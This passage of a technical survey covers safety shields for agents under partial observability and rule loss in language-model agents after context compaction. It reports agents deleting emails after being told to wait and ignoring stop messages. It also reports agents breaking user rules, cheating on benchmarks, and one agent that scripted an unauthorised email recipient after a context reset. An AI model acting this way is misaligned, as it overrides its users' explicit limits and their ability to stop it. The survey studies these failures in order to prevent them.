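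For the rice, they adjusted the threshold above which the filter stops the pour, using conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from past cases with known outcomes. They recorded the spill probability that the model had predicted in each of 50 runs that ended in a spill, and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these values. If a new spill is like the recorded ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to hold any rank among all 51, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most 6/51, or about 12%. The threshold came out at 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch.

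| Share of 50 runs in which the filter let the robot pour | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle, which is unsafe | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle, which is safe | 18% | 60% |

The two filters were equally safe, but the colour-only filter achieved this by stopping almost every pour. Calibration controls how often a filter misses danger but does not make the model better at distinguishing danger from safety, so a poorly informed filter has to block more safe actions to reach the same miss rate.

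### What no memory can recover

A memory is computed from the history, so it cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the history does. If the door sensor showed "alarm" 20% of the time whether the machine was live or off, the risk would stay at 30% after any number of readings, and no window, recurrent network or Transformer could improve on that estimate.

A task may not have reached this limit even if a single observation scores poorly. One reading from the sensor in the original example scores 0.27, about as low as colour images of the wax, but two readings together score 0.45, and the score approaches 1 with enough readings. An engineer should therefore test the whole history as well as single observations. A low score may also mean that the classifier was too simple, because the test gives only a lower bound.

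For the wax, the colour history might contain useful clues, such as how long the pan has been on the plate. The colour-only model had a recurrent memory, so its failure shows that it didn't extract enough from that history, not that the information was absent. For the rice, memory can't help if the camera has never seen inside the bottle or recorded anyone filling it. The remedy is a new sensor, or an action that reveals the missing information, like the extra reading at the door.

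### Measuring the caution a representation forces

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to compare representations before building a filter on them. The method needs only recorded actions, each labelled safe or unsafe by its outcome. It groups these into cells, each holding similar actions taken in situations that look similar in the representation. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

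Suppose the hospital robot's records contain 100 attempts to enter the kitchen from the corridor, 20 of them while contaminated. If the representation includes only the view of the corridor, all 100 attempts share one cell and the overlap is 100%. A filter that stops all 20 unsafe attempts must also stop the 80 safe ones. If the representation also includes the stage of the rule, the attempts fall into two cells and the overlap is zero.

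The same proof works in general. If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions, it must refuse every cell that contains one. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in those cells, so it is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives an earlier measure of how much true safety varies among states that the encoder cannot tell apart, but computing it requires the true state.

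Mootz and colleagues tested the overlap with a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. A block sits in a random place and appears only in the camera images. They built three filters and calibrated each one to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The table shows the results, including the share of goals reached when a planner used each filter.

| How the filter uses safety labels | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the danger | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
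|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a classifier on the planner's world model | 96–97% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Adds them to the world model's training | 94–96% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Trains a separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner's world model had discarded information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. The filter built on this model still met its 2% target overall because most dangers came from the walls. With the filter that used a separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but 6% of episodes ended in a wall contact, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two filters.

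The overlap identified the best design but is only a rough guide. Adding the labels to the world model's training lowered the overlap slightly, yet the resulting filter refused slightly more safe actions. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and the block refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier on the separate encoder, so refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use its inputs. The overlap values also depend on the number of cells, and the experiments cover only one simulated maze.

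Noisy sensors cause a more basic problem. At the door, a live machine sometimes gives two quiet readings, so with enough data every combination of readings includes an unsafe crossing. The overlap is then 100% whether the memory is good or bad. It is more informative to compare the refusal rates of agents that miss danger equally often. An agent that remembers both readings and crosses only when both are quiet crosses in 4% of the cases where the machine is live and refuses in 36% of the cases where it is off. An agent that remembers only the last reading can match the 4% by crossing one time in five when that reading is quiet, but it then refuses in 84% of the cases where the machine is off.

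### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent completes 300 test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)^300. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is an upper bound with 95% confidence. For *N* episodes, the bound is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}$$

This gives 1.0% for 300 episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to certify learned policies and calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of episodes. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that medical statisticians use it for complications that have not yet occurred.

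Now suppose that histories requiring memory, such as an early alarm followed by a long quiet stretch, occur in 2% of episodes, or about six of the 300. With *N* = 6, the bound is 39%, so an agent that fails in more than a third of these episodes could still have produced the clean record. An agent that violates the limit in 30% of them and in no others has an overall violation rate of 0.6% and would pass the whole test about one time in six.

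Lowering the bound for this history to 1% takes 299 episodes that contain it, and collecting that many takes about 15,000 ordinary episodes. A tester who can create the history on purpose needs only the 299. This approach splits the risk into the probability of the history and the probability of a violation given the history. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the idea of estimating rare events from such intermediate stages back to 1951.

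### A testing procedure

An engineer can start by listing, for each constraint, the histories in which an early event should change a later decision, such as an alarm before a quiet reading or a visit to the ward before a long walk. The list should cover the longest gap that can occur in deployment, and warnings that a later event cancels. Each dangerous history needs a harmless counterpart that ends with the same observation, because otherwise an agent that always refuses would pass. Mootz and colleagues built 600 such pairs, identical except for the position of the block. The classifier on the planner's world model did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair.

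The next step is to test each history deliberately. The agent should go through the whole history itself, because starting it just before the decision would give it a memory it did not build. If a history is run 299 times without a failure, its failure rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. With ten histories, the chance that at least one of these bounds is wrong can be as high as 40%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each history needs 528 runs without a failure.

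The engineer then calibrates the risk estimate on data not used to train the memory or the critic. For a 2% limit on missed danger, conformal calibration needs at least 49 dangerous cases. Calibrating separately for each critical history avoids the problem in the maze, where the overall rate was 2% but the rate for the block was 15%. The calibration data should also come from the policy that will be deployed. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, so their guarantee does not cover the actions a planner proposes.

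The direction of a safety estimate's errors matters as well as their size. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, an insulin controller's predicted risk fell on the same side of the safety threshold as the risk calculated afterwards in 98.1% of steps. The prediction exceeded the threshold in 47.6% of steps and the later calculation did in 49.3%, which implies that the controller missed a risk above the threshold in about 1.8% of steps and raised a false alarm in only 0.1%. Because the later calculation used the controller's own risk formula, the comparison could not reveal dangers that the formula leaves out.

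Finally, the engineer repeats these tests on agents retrained with longer and shorter memories. If a longer memory reduces violations after an early warning, the shorter one was losing the warning. If no length helps, the engineer should check whether any sensor ever showed the danger, and whether training gave the agent a reason to remember it.

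## Blocking unsafe actions at run time

Testing can show how often an agent fails, but stopping a failure in progress takes a safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions as in the tests with the wax and the rice. Engineers who have a model of the environment can use it to compute a filter called a shield, which avoids the misjudged risks of learned filters. Under partial observability, a shield needs its own memory because the safety of an action depends on the hidden state.

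### Tracking which states are possible

The simplest memory for a shield is the belief support, the set of hidden states that are still possible given the history. This is all the memory a shield needs if it must rule out every violation, because it can't allow any chance of a dangerous state, however small. Building the shield therefore requires knowing which transitions and observations can occur, but not their probabilities.

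*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) shows how to compute such shields offline. The method looks for the winning region, which contains every support from which some policy never enters a bad state and reaches a goal with probability 1. A model with *n* states has up to 2^*n* − 1 supports, and every exact algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. To avoid listing every support, the method starts from those in which the agent is certain to be at a goal, then uses a logic solver to add others from which a simple policy safely reaches the region found so far. The result may be smaller than the full winning region, but it is always safe. The method handled problems with billions of supports.

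At run time, the shield updates the support *B* after action *a* and observation *o*:

$$B'=\{\,s' : T(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } O(o\mid s',a)>0\,\}$$

This is Bayes' rule with every probability reduced to "possible" or "impossible". To check a proposed action, the shield goes through three steps:

1. It collects every state that could follow from any state in *B*.
2. For each observation that could come next, it keeps the states that can produce it, which gives one new support per observation.
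3. It allows the action only if all these supports lie in the winning region.

For the agent at the door, the support starts as {live, off}. Staying out is always safe, but crossing is safe only if "live" is no longer in the support. A live machine sometimes gives a quiet reading, so quiet readings never remove "live". The agent can therefore never cross, just as under a cost budget of zero, even though ten quiet readings in a row reduce the risk to about 4 in 10 million.

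Now suppose the room also has a lamp that lights only when the machine is off. Seeing it lit once rules out "live", so the agent may cross. This holds even if the lamp lights only one time in ten while the machine is off, though the agent may then need many looks to see it lit. A support shield is useful when some observation is impossible in the dangerous state, however inaccurate the sensor is otherwise.

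### Shields during learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning on six grid tasks. Over 5,000 training episodes, a standard learning algorithm averaged 3,153 violations per task without a shield and had none with one. Giving the agent the support as an extra input, without a shield, sped up learning but did not make it safe.

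The shield also helped the agent find rewards. In a maze of hidden traps called Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one survived and reached the exit after about 47. In Evade, the agent must escape from a faster robot and can use a step to scan the whole grid. In one recorded run, the shield blocked two of the moves because the robot could have been nearby. The agent scanned instead, which shrank the support.

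Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations during training, while fading it out gradually led to 27. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) built similar shields into a planner that searches ahead before each action, with a negligible effect on its running time.

### Splitting a shield into parts

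Large problems remained intractable because the number of supports grows quickly. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the environment and compute a separate shield for each part. For Obstacle and Refuel, a task in which a rover must not run out of fuel, the parts are the four quadrants of the grid. Evade and Intercept also have a second moving robot, so each part covers one quadrant for the agent and one for the robot, which makes 16 parts.

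Each part also includes the states just outside its border that the agent could enter in one step, and treats them as places where movement ends. If the goal lies outside the part, the border states that lead towards it serve as the part's goal. At run time, each part tracks the possible states in its area, and the agent may take only actions that all parts allow.

The table gives the number of states and the computing time in seconds for some of the tasks, with the grid size after each task's name. The time limit was 100,000 seconds.

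| Task | States, whole | Time, whole | States, one part | Time, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 6 | 37 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Obstacle 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle 20 | 401 | Over limit | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel 16 | 4,609 | Over limit | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Evade 16 | Over limit | Over limit | 14,501 | 9,601 |
| Intercept 16 | 49,235 | Over limit | 10,032 | 4,601 |

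Splitting does not help on the smallest problems, but on larger ones it cuts the time by a factor of four to seven or makes the computation possible. According to the paper's abstract, splitting makes it possible to solve problems two orders of magnitude larger, but these figures do not show that. The largest problem with a published size that needed splitting has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest one solved without it.

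Agents with either kind of shield had no violations. During training, 90% of runs succeeded with a whole shield, 75% with the split shield and 25% with none. After training, both shielded agents succeeded in 95% of runs and the unshielded agent in 40%. On small tasks, the split shield needed slightly more training data to reach a similar reward. No whole shield exists for the large tasks, but agents with the split shield earned much more reward on them than unshielded agents. Starting some training episodes inside the separate parts shortened learning there from about 3,500 episodes to 2,000.

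The proof shows that the combined shield never lets the agent into a bad state, but not that the agent always has a permitted action. Suppose the agent could be in either of two quadrants, and the shield for one allows only "up" while the shield for the other allows only "down". The agent then has no permitted move. A shield computed for the whole grid would have kept it out of that situation. The researchers chose every division by hand and suggest that software could instead look for weakly connected regions.

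### Using probabilities instead

The original Obstacle task suits a support shield because the agent always sees correctly whether it is on a trap or at the exit. When Scarbro and Mangal (2026) added errors to these observations in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the support shield blocked every available action at some point in 98% to 99% of runs. In TaxiNet, a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, no winning region existed. They point out that support tracking treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001.

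The alternative is a threshold on the belief. If Ω(*s*) is the set of actions that are safe in state *s*, the shield allows action *a* when

$$\sum_{s:\,a\in\Omega(s)} b(s)\ \ge\ \beta$$

With *β* = 0.95, this is the 5% rule at the door, and the agent may cross after two quiet readings. However, the check requires the sensor's error rates. Scarbro and Mangal estimate them as ranges from labelled data, then test each action against the worst belief the ranges allow. Suppose the data show only that a live machine gives a quiet reading 10% to 30% of the time, and an off machine 70% to 90%. After two quiet readings, the worst-case risk is 7.3%, still above 5%, so the agent needs a third quiet reading, which lowers the risk to 3.3%.

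Each shield ran 200 times per task with a trained controller. For each method, the table shows the share of runs that failed and the share that got stuck with no allowed action, at the threshold with the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed, stuck | Obstacle with errors: failed, stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states only | Blocked from the start in almost all runs | 1–2%, 98–99% |
| One belief, from estimated error rates | 35.5%, 15.5% | 16%, 52% |
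| Worst case over a range of beliefs | 25.5%, 21.5% | 6%, 80% |

Using probabilities made some runs possible, but the failure rates are still high. These rates are consistent with the guarantee, which is that a run of *H* steps in these tests is safe with probability at least *β*^*H*, provided that the true error rates lie in the estimated ranges. With *β* = 0.95 and TaxiNet's 20 steps, this lower bound is only 36%. Raising it to 95% would require a threshold of about 99.75% at each step. The worst-case shield was also too slow for the two larger tasks in the study.

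Limiting the risk of the whole episode brings back the problem of the rover in the cave, whose permitted actions depended on what it would have done after a different reading. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that every shield has this problem, even when the agent sees the whole state. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to a left or right room, each with a shortcut that is certain to cause an accident, and the limit on accidents is 50%. Using the shortcut in only one room gives a 50% risk, which is acceptable, but using it in both makes an accident certain. A shield that observes the agent in the left room has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one.

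One solution is to assume the worst about the other branches, but in tests this blocked as many actions as a shield that tolerates no risk. Heck and colleagues instead build a list of permitted histories, from logs or while the agent runs, and add a history only if the total stays within the limit. This keeps the guarantee and allows many more actions, though the list can become very long.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) applies a barrier function to the beliefs of robots whose positions are continuous. The belief consists of thousands of guesses about the robot's position. The barrier function measures the safety margin and is at least zero while the system is safe. At each moment, a filter makes the smallest change to the proposed movement that keeps the margin from dropping below zero. Calibration on sampled cases extends the safety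 guarantee from single moments to a finite period. A separate controller reduces uncertainty when it is too high for the robot to proceed. In one experiment, a robot located itself by bumping into walls.

### Barrier conditions in training only

All these shields need a model while the agent runs. *BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) trains a Transformer to behave safely without one. A robot must reach a goal among obstacles that it detects only at short range. The Transformer uses a memory of the last 12 observations and the actions between them to compute a correction to a simple controller that steers towards the goal. It also learns to predict how the robot will move.

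During training, the Transformer predicts six steps ahead, and a learned barrier function *h* scores each predicted observation. The condition is

$$h(o_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\mu)\,h(o_t)$$

with *μ* = 0.3, so the safety margin may shrink by at most 30% per step. Training penalises predicted violations. A separate optimiser, which uses the simulator, also works out the smallest corrections that satisfy the condition over all six steps, and the Transformer learns to imitate the first of them. After training, only the Transformer remains, and nothing checks its actions.

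Chauhan and Garg compared it with their own versions of four other methods on three simulated robots, with 96 episodes each. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision and the share that also reached the goal. ConBaT is a Transformer that corrects its actions at run time with a learned critic. The model-based planner knows the exact dynamics and solves an optimisation problem at every step.

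| Robot | BarrierFormer | ConBaT | Model-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100%, 98% | 73%, 69% | 99%, 96% |
| Car | 98%, 94% | 65%, 22% | 98%, 95% |
| Drone | 95%, 90% | 92%, 89% | 94%, 94% |

BarrierFormer came close to the planner's performance while taking about 5 microseconds per decision, compared with the planner's 3 to 9 milliseconds. The point mass avoided collisions in 100% of episodes when training checked the condition six steps ahead, but in only 84% when training checked it one step ahead.

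The experiments provide weaker evidence about memory, because the 12-step history covers only about a third of a second and the robot always observes its own position and speed, so only distant obstacles are hidden. A 32-step history made the movement predictions more accurate on unfamiliar control signals, but Chauhan and Garg did not test whether history length affects collisions. The robot's memory no longer includes an obstacle it saw a second ago, whereas a support shield keeps treating a danger as possible until an observation rules it out.

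BarrierFormer also gives up the safety guarantee. A barrier condition ensures safety only if the barrier function is correct and every action satisfies the condition. Here the function comes from sampled data, the optimiser may break the condition when it finds no solution, and the Transformer only approximates the optimiser. The point mass had no collisions in testing, but its true collision rate could still be as high as 3.1%, at 95% confidence. It also avoided every collision when it moved 20% faster or slower than in training. When random disturbances shifted it at every step by a typical distance close to its own radius, the share of collision-free runs fell to 54%. Chauhan and Garg describe these as empirical tests, "not formal robust safety guarantees".

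### What must be known in advance

| Method | Needed before deployment | Kept at run time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support shield | Every possible transition and observation, in a finite model | The set of possible states | No violations |
| Shield with a range of beliefs | Transition probabilities and labelled sensor data | Upper and lower bounds on each state's probability | A minimum chance of safety, which falls with every step |
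| BarrierFormer | A simulator and a basic controller | The last 12 observations and the actions between them | None |

Goodall and Belardinelli find that safety similarly varies among RECREG's three ways of estimating risk. The agent is safe from the first training episode if the model is known, has a statistical guarantee of safety if the model is estimated, and becomes safe only in the long run if it learns the risk directly.

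A support shield's guarantee depends on a complete model. If a rule only forbids bad states, including transitions that never happen makes the shield more cautious but still safe, while omitting one that can happen may be dangerous. Suppose a wiring fault makes the lamp at the door light 1% of the time while the machine is live. The shield removes "live" from its set of possible states the first time the lamp lights and, since the machine never changes, never restores it. If the machine is live, an agent that keeps looking until the lamp lights would cross in front of it within 100 looks in 63% of cases, and eventually in all of them.

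## Keeping instructions in language-model agents whose context is shortened

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its owner's computer. It trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan, and kept going while she sent messages telling it to stop. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it stopped only when she killed the processes on the machine that ran it.

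The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the agent had to shorten its record of the session, a step called compaction, and lost the instruction in the process. The agent later replied that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but this is weak evidence that it still had the rule when it acted, because her question had just repeated it. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", whereas she had worded her orders differently.

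### The context window as memory

A language model normally learns nothing lasting during a session. Before each response, the surrounding program, called the harness, sends the model the text of the session so far. This text, called the context, contains the user's messages, the model's own replies and the results of its tool calls, such as the emails it has opened. The context window is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take in at once. While the full history fits in the window, the model can attend to all of it, so an early instruction is as available as a recent one, though the model may give it little weight.

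When the window fills up, the harness replaces older text with a shorter version, usually a summary that a language model writes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

$$\ell(H)\ \ge\ \alpha L_{\max}$$

where *ℓ*(*H*) is the length of the history in tokens, *L*max is the size of the window and *α* is the fraction at which compaction starts. Most harnesses set *α* at 90% to 95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Some compact much earlier. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) names one reason, context rot, which is the tendency of models to work less well as their context grows.

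In tests by Wang and colleagues, compaction shortened 100,000 tokens to between about 350 and 860. The summary of a 10,000-token history was almost as long as that of a 100,000-token one, so an instruction in the longer history had to share nearly the same space with ten times as much material. Anything the summary omits is lost to the model unless a tool or the user supplies it again.

### Why a lost instruction is a case of partial observability

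Suppose two people ask an agent to clean up their inboxes. One forbids deletions until she approves them, and the other wants junk deleted immediately. If compaction turns both requests into "delete promotional and spam emails", the first user's rule still applies but becomes part of the hidden state. The agent receives the same text in both sessions, so it has to behave the same way in both. Kaelbling and colleagues' robot had the same problem in corridors that looked alike.

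Tracking Yue's rule takes very little memory because a finite automaton needs only two states, "not approved" and "approved", one fewer than for the hospital robot. But unlike the hospital robot's rule, Yue's arrived during the session, as one message among hundreds of emails, so the agent could lose the rule itself as well as its record of whether approval had been given.

The agent at the door can tell that its information is incomplete, so it takes another reading. The inbox agent could similarly ask the user whether it may delete anything, which would take almost no effort. But a summary that omits a rule looks just like the summary of a session that never had one, so the agent has no particular reason to ask.

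### Repeating the inbox deletion under controlled conditions

Wang and colleagues reproduced Yue's situation with an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had tools to list, read and delete emails. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once, using OpenClaw's summary instructions. After that, a scripted user sent only messages such as "keep going" and never approved a deletion.

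They produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each with five different phrases, which gave 100 sessions.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

The summary instructions include a section for the user's constraints, but only 25 of the 100 sessions continued from a summary that kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

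The zero before compaction comes from only 20 separate runs, because each set of five sessions shares one history up to the summary. The true rate could therefore be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The experiment also has no group that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the 30 might have happened anyway. The comparison between 30 and 13 is better controlled, because both groups continued from the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in whether the rule was restated.

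### Which instructions survive a summary

Wang and colleagues measured the loss more widely by placing 15 test rules in long histories of ordinary chat, tool use or online research. The rules included "never include my name in your replies" and "show me what you're about to do and wait". A language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule, and agreed with a human on all 50 cases that both rated.

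Across eight ways of compacting the context, the summaries kept an average of 17% of the rules, but the results varied widely. Keeping only the five most recent turns lost practically every rule, since the rule came in the first message. GPT-5.4-mini, which had histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% of the rules in research sessions with one set of summary instructions and 26% with another. In chats, the first set kept only 7%. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the average falls to 6%.

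The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b, with OpenClaw's instructions, kept a rule in tool-use sessions. It kept rules more often when the history was shorter and when the rule came later. The best retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens.

| Position of the rule | History of 50,000 tokens | History of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message before compaction | 81% | 80% |

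Wang and colleagues attribute the better retention of late rules to their closeness to the request for a summary, which comes right after the history. Safety rules tend to come at the beginning, where retention is worst. Stressing that a rule was important raised its retention in the same setting from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

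These rules had nothing to do with the surrounding conversation, which may make them easier to drop. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 rules that people had written into real software requests. No method kept more than 29% of them, but the model still picked the action that respected the rule in 80% to 86% of cases. A model can follow a rule that the summary leaves out because the work already done in the session can reflect that rule.

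### What happens when the rule is gone

In 1,323 episodes with seven models, Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the consequences of shortening the context. In each episode, the context states a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does some harmless work before receiving a request that it would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. A program, rather than a model, checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect.

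No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of episodes on average, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The average was 47% with no rule, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect on average. DeepSeek did worse after compaction (59%) than with no rule (37%). Chen suggests that the summary drops the rule while making the pending task look normal, but each rate comes from 27 episodes, so chance could explain part of DeepSeek's gap.

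Whether the summary kept the rule mattered most. In 405 episodes with five of the models, some with text designed to make the summary omit the rule, the models never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Three judge models rechecked 81 episodes with ordinary compaction by majority vote and found violation rates of 0% and 40%, respectively. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

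After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit or an approved region for software releases, but by only 6 points for general norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn general norms in training, so compaction can't remove them. A test that covers only these norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

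Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, to find out whether the summary or the agent caused the rule violations. The table gives the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke a company rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

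GLM had seemed immune to the problem because its own summaries kept the rule, but it broke the rule in about half the runs when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. This is a little too strong, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranges from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries should repeat the safety tests.

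### Repeated compaction on long tasks

A long task can involve many compactions, and each summary is based on the previous one, so once a rule is missing, nothing in the context restores it. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

Salle and colleagues tracked this process in more capable agents on tasks lasting hours. One benchmark asks the agent to rebuild a program after running it and reading its documentation. To prevent cheating, the first message tells the agent to write an original implementation, not to copy the original program, and not to use the internet. The instructions for the summary explicitly ask for constraints that should persist.

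On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. This number varied greatly between models.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which reduced GPT-5.4's average number of compactions from 15 per run to 2. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did not change measurably on this benchmark or on one about reproducing research papers. But with early compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research-paper benchmark instead of about 0.60.

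Their explanation is that an agent's progress is saved in files, which it can read again after a compaction. The goal is fixed, and the summary nearly always keeps it. The rules about how to work exist only in the context, and breaking them does not affect the benchmark score unless someone also checks for cheating. A developer who chose a compaction method by benchmark score would have no warning that it drops rules.

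Salle and colleagues found no sign that the missing rules caused cheating. In the runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. The researchers note that cheating could instead cause the rules to go missing, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule against it.

They also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, which contained 269 constraints from users. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the lower figure is a poor guide to what deployed agents lose. The real sessions involved different models, and more than a third of the constraints described features to build, which are closely tied to the task. The summaries lost only 6% of those, but they lost 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of limits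 on what the agent should do or touch, such as Yue's rule.

### When the rule is still in the context

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context. In the inbox test, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions even though the user had just repeated the rule. In one session, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same response, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Avoiding compaction doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues compared how often gpt-oss-120b followed a rule under four conditions. In the main test, the model chose between two actions, so guessing would score 50%. In a smaller test with six of the rules, it wrote its own responses and tool calls.

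| What the model received | Followed the rule, two choices | Followed the rule, free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of 100,000 tokens, without the rule | 46–51% | 28% |
| Full history, with the rule at the beginning | 59–71% | 73% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 48–61% | 32% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 93–100% | 99.7% |

In the free responses, compaction lowered compliance by about 42 percentage points compared with the full history. But the full history led to compliance 26 points lower than a summary with the rule at the end. For two smaller models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B, a rule at the beginning of the full history raised compliance by less than 2 points, and both did better with the summary.

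Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that compliance with prohibitions declines before compliance with requirements. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of cases at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number over the same turns. Gamage attributes the decline to attention spreading over more text. Gemma 4 31B followed the ban throughout, for reasons the study doesn't establish. A monitor that checked only whether the agent met its requirements would have missed Mistral's violations.

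Chen's finding that agents never broke a rule when they could see their full history doesn't contradict this, because those histories were short. The history Chen used to rule out an effect of length had 5,900 tokens. The studies suggest that agents follow a visible rule reliably in contexts of a few thousand tokens and much less reliably in contexts of 100,000, at least for the models tested. None of these experiments includes the strongest current models, which may do better.

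### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy is to copy each rule word for word into a buffer that compaction can't alter, and to put it back into the context after every compaction. With rules pinned this way, none of the seven models broke a rule in 189 episodes, so the violation rate was below 1.6% at 95% confidence. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens. Agents completed 99% of permitted requests with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule stood in its original place, so pinning didn't make them overcautious. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the buffer made no difference.

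Many harnesses already protect the system message, where the developer describes the agent's job. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message. When the rule came from the user, a memory entry or a tool's output, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 points, respectively.

After the deletions, OpenClaw wrote Yue's rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file effectively survives compaction, but Chen's result for memory entries shows that this isn't enough. The agent still loses the rule if the harness loads the entry once and later summarises it with everything else, so the harness has to load the entry again after each compaction.

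An agent can also lose track of its task when its context is reset. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report of October 17, 2026 on an internal agent whose context was reset mid-task. The agent then pursued an unrelated malicious task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an email, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload both the task and the agent's permissions before it allows another tool call. Developers can test this by forcing a reset before release and watching what the agent does next.

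### Extracting rules from the conversation

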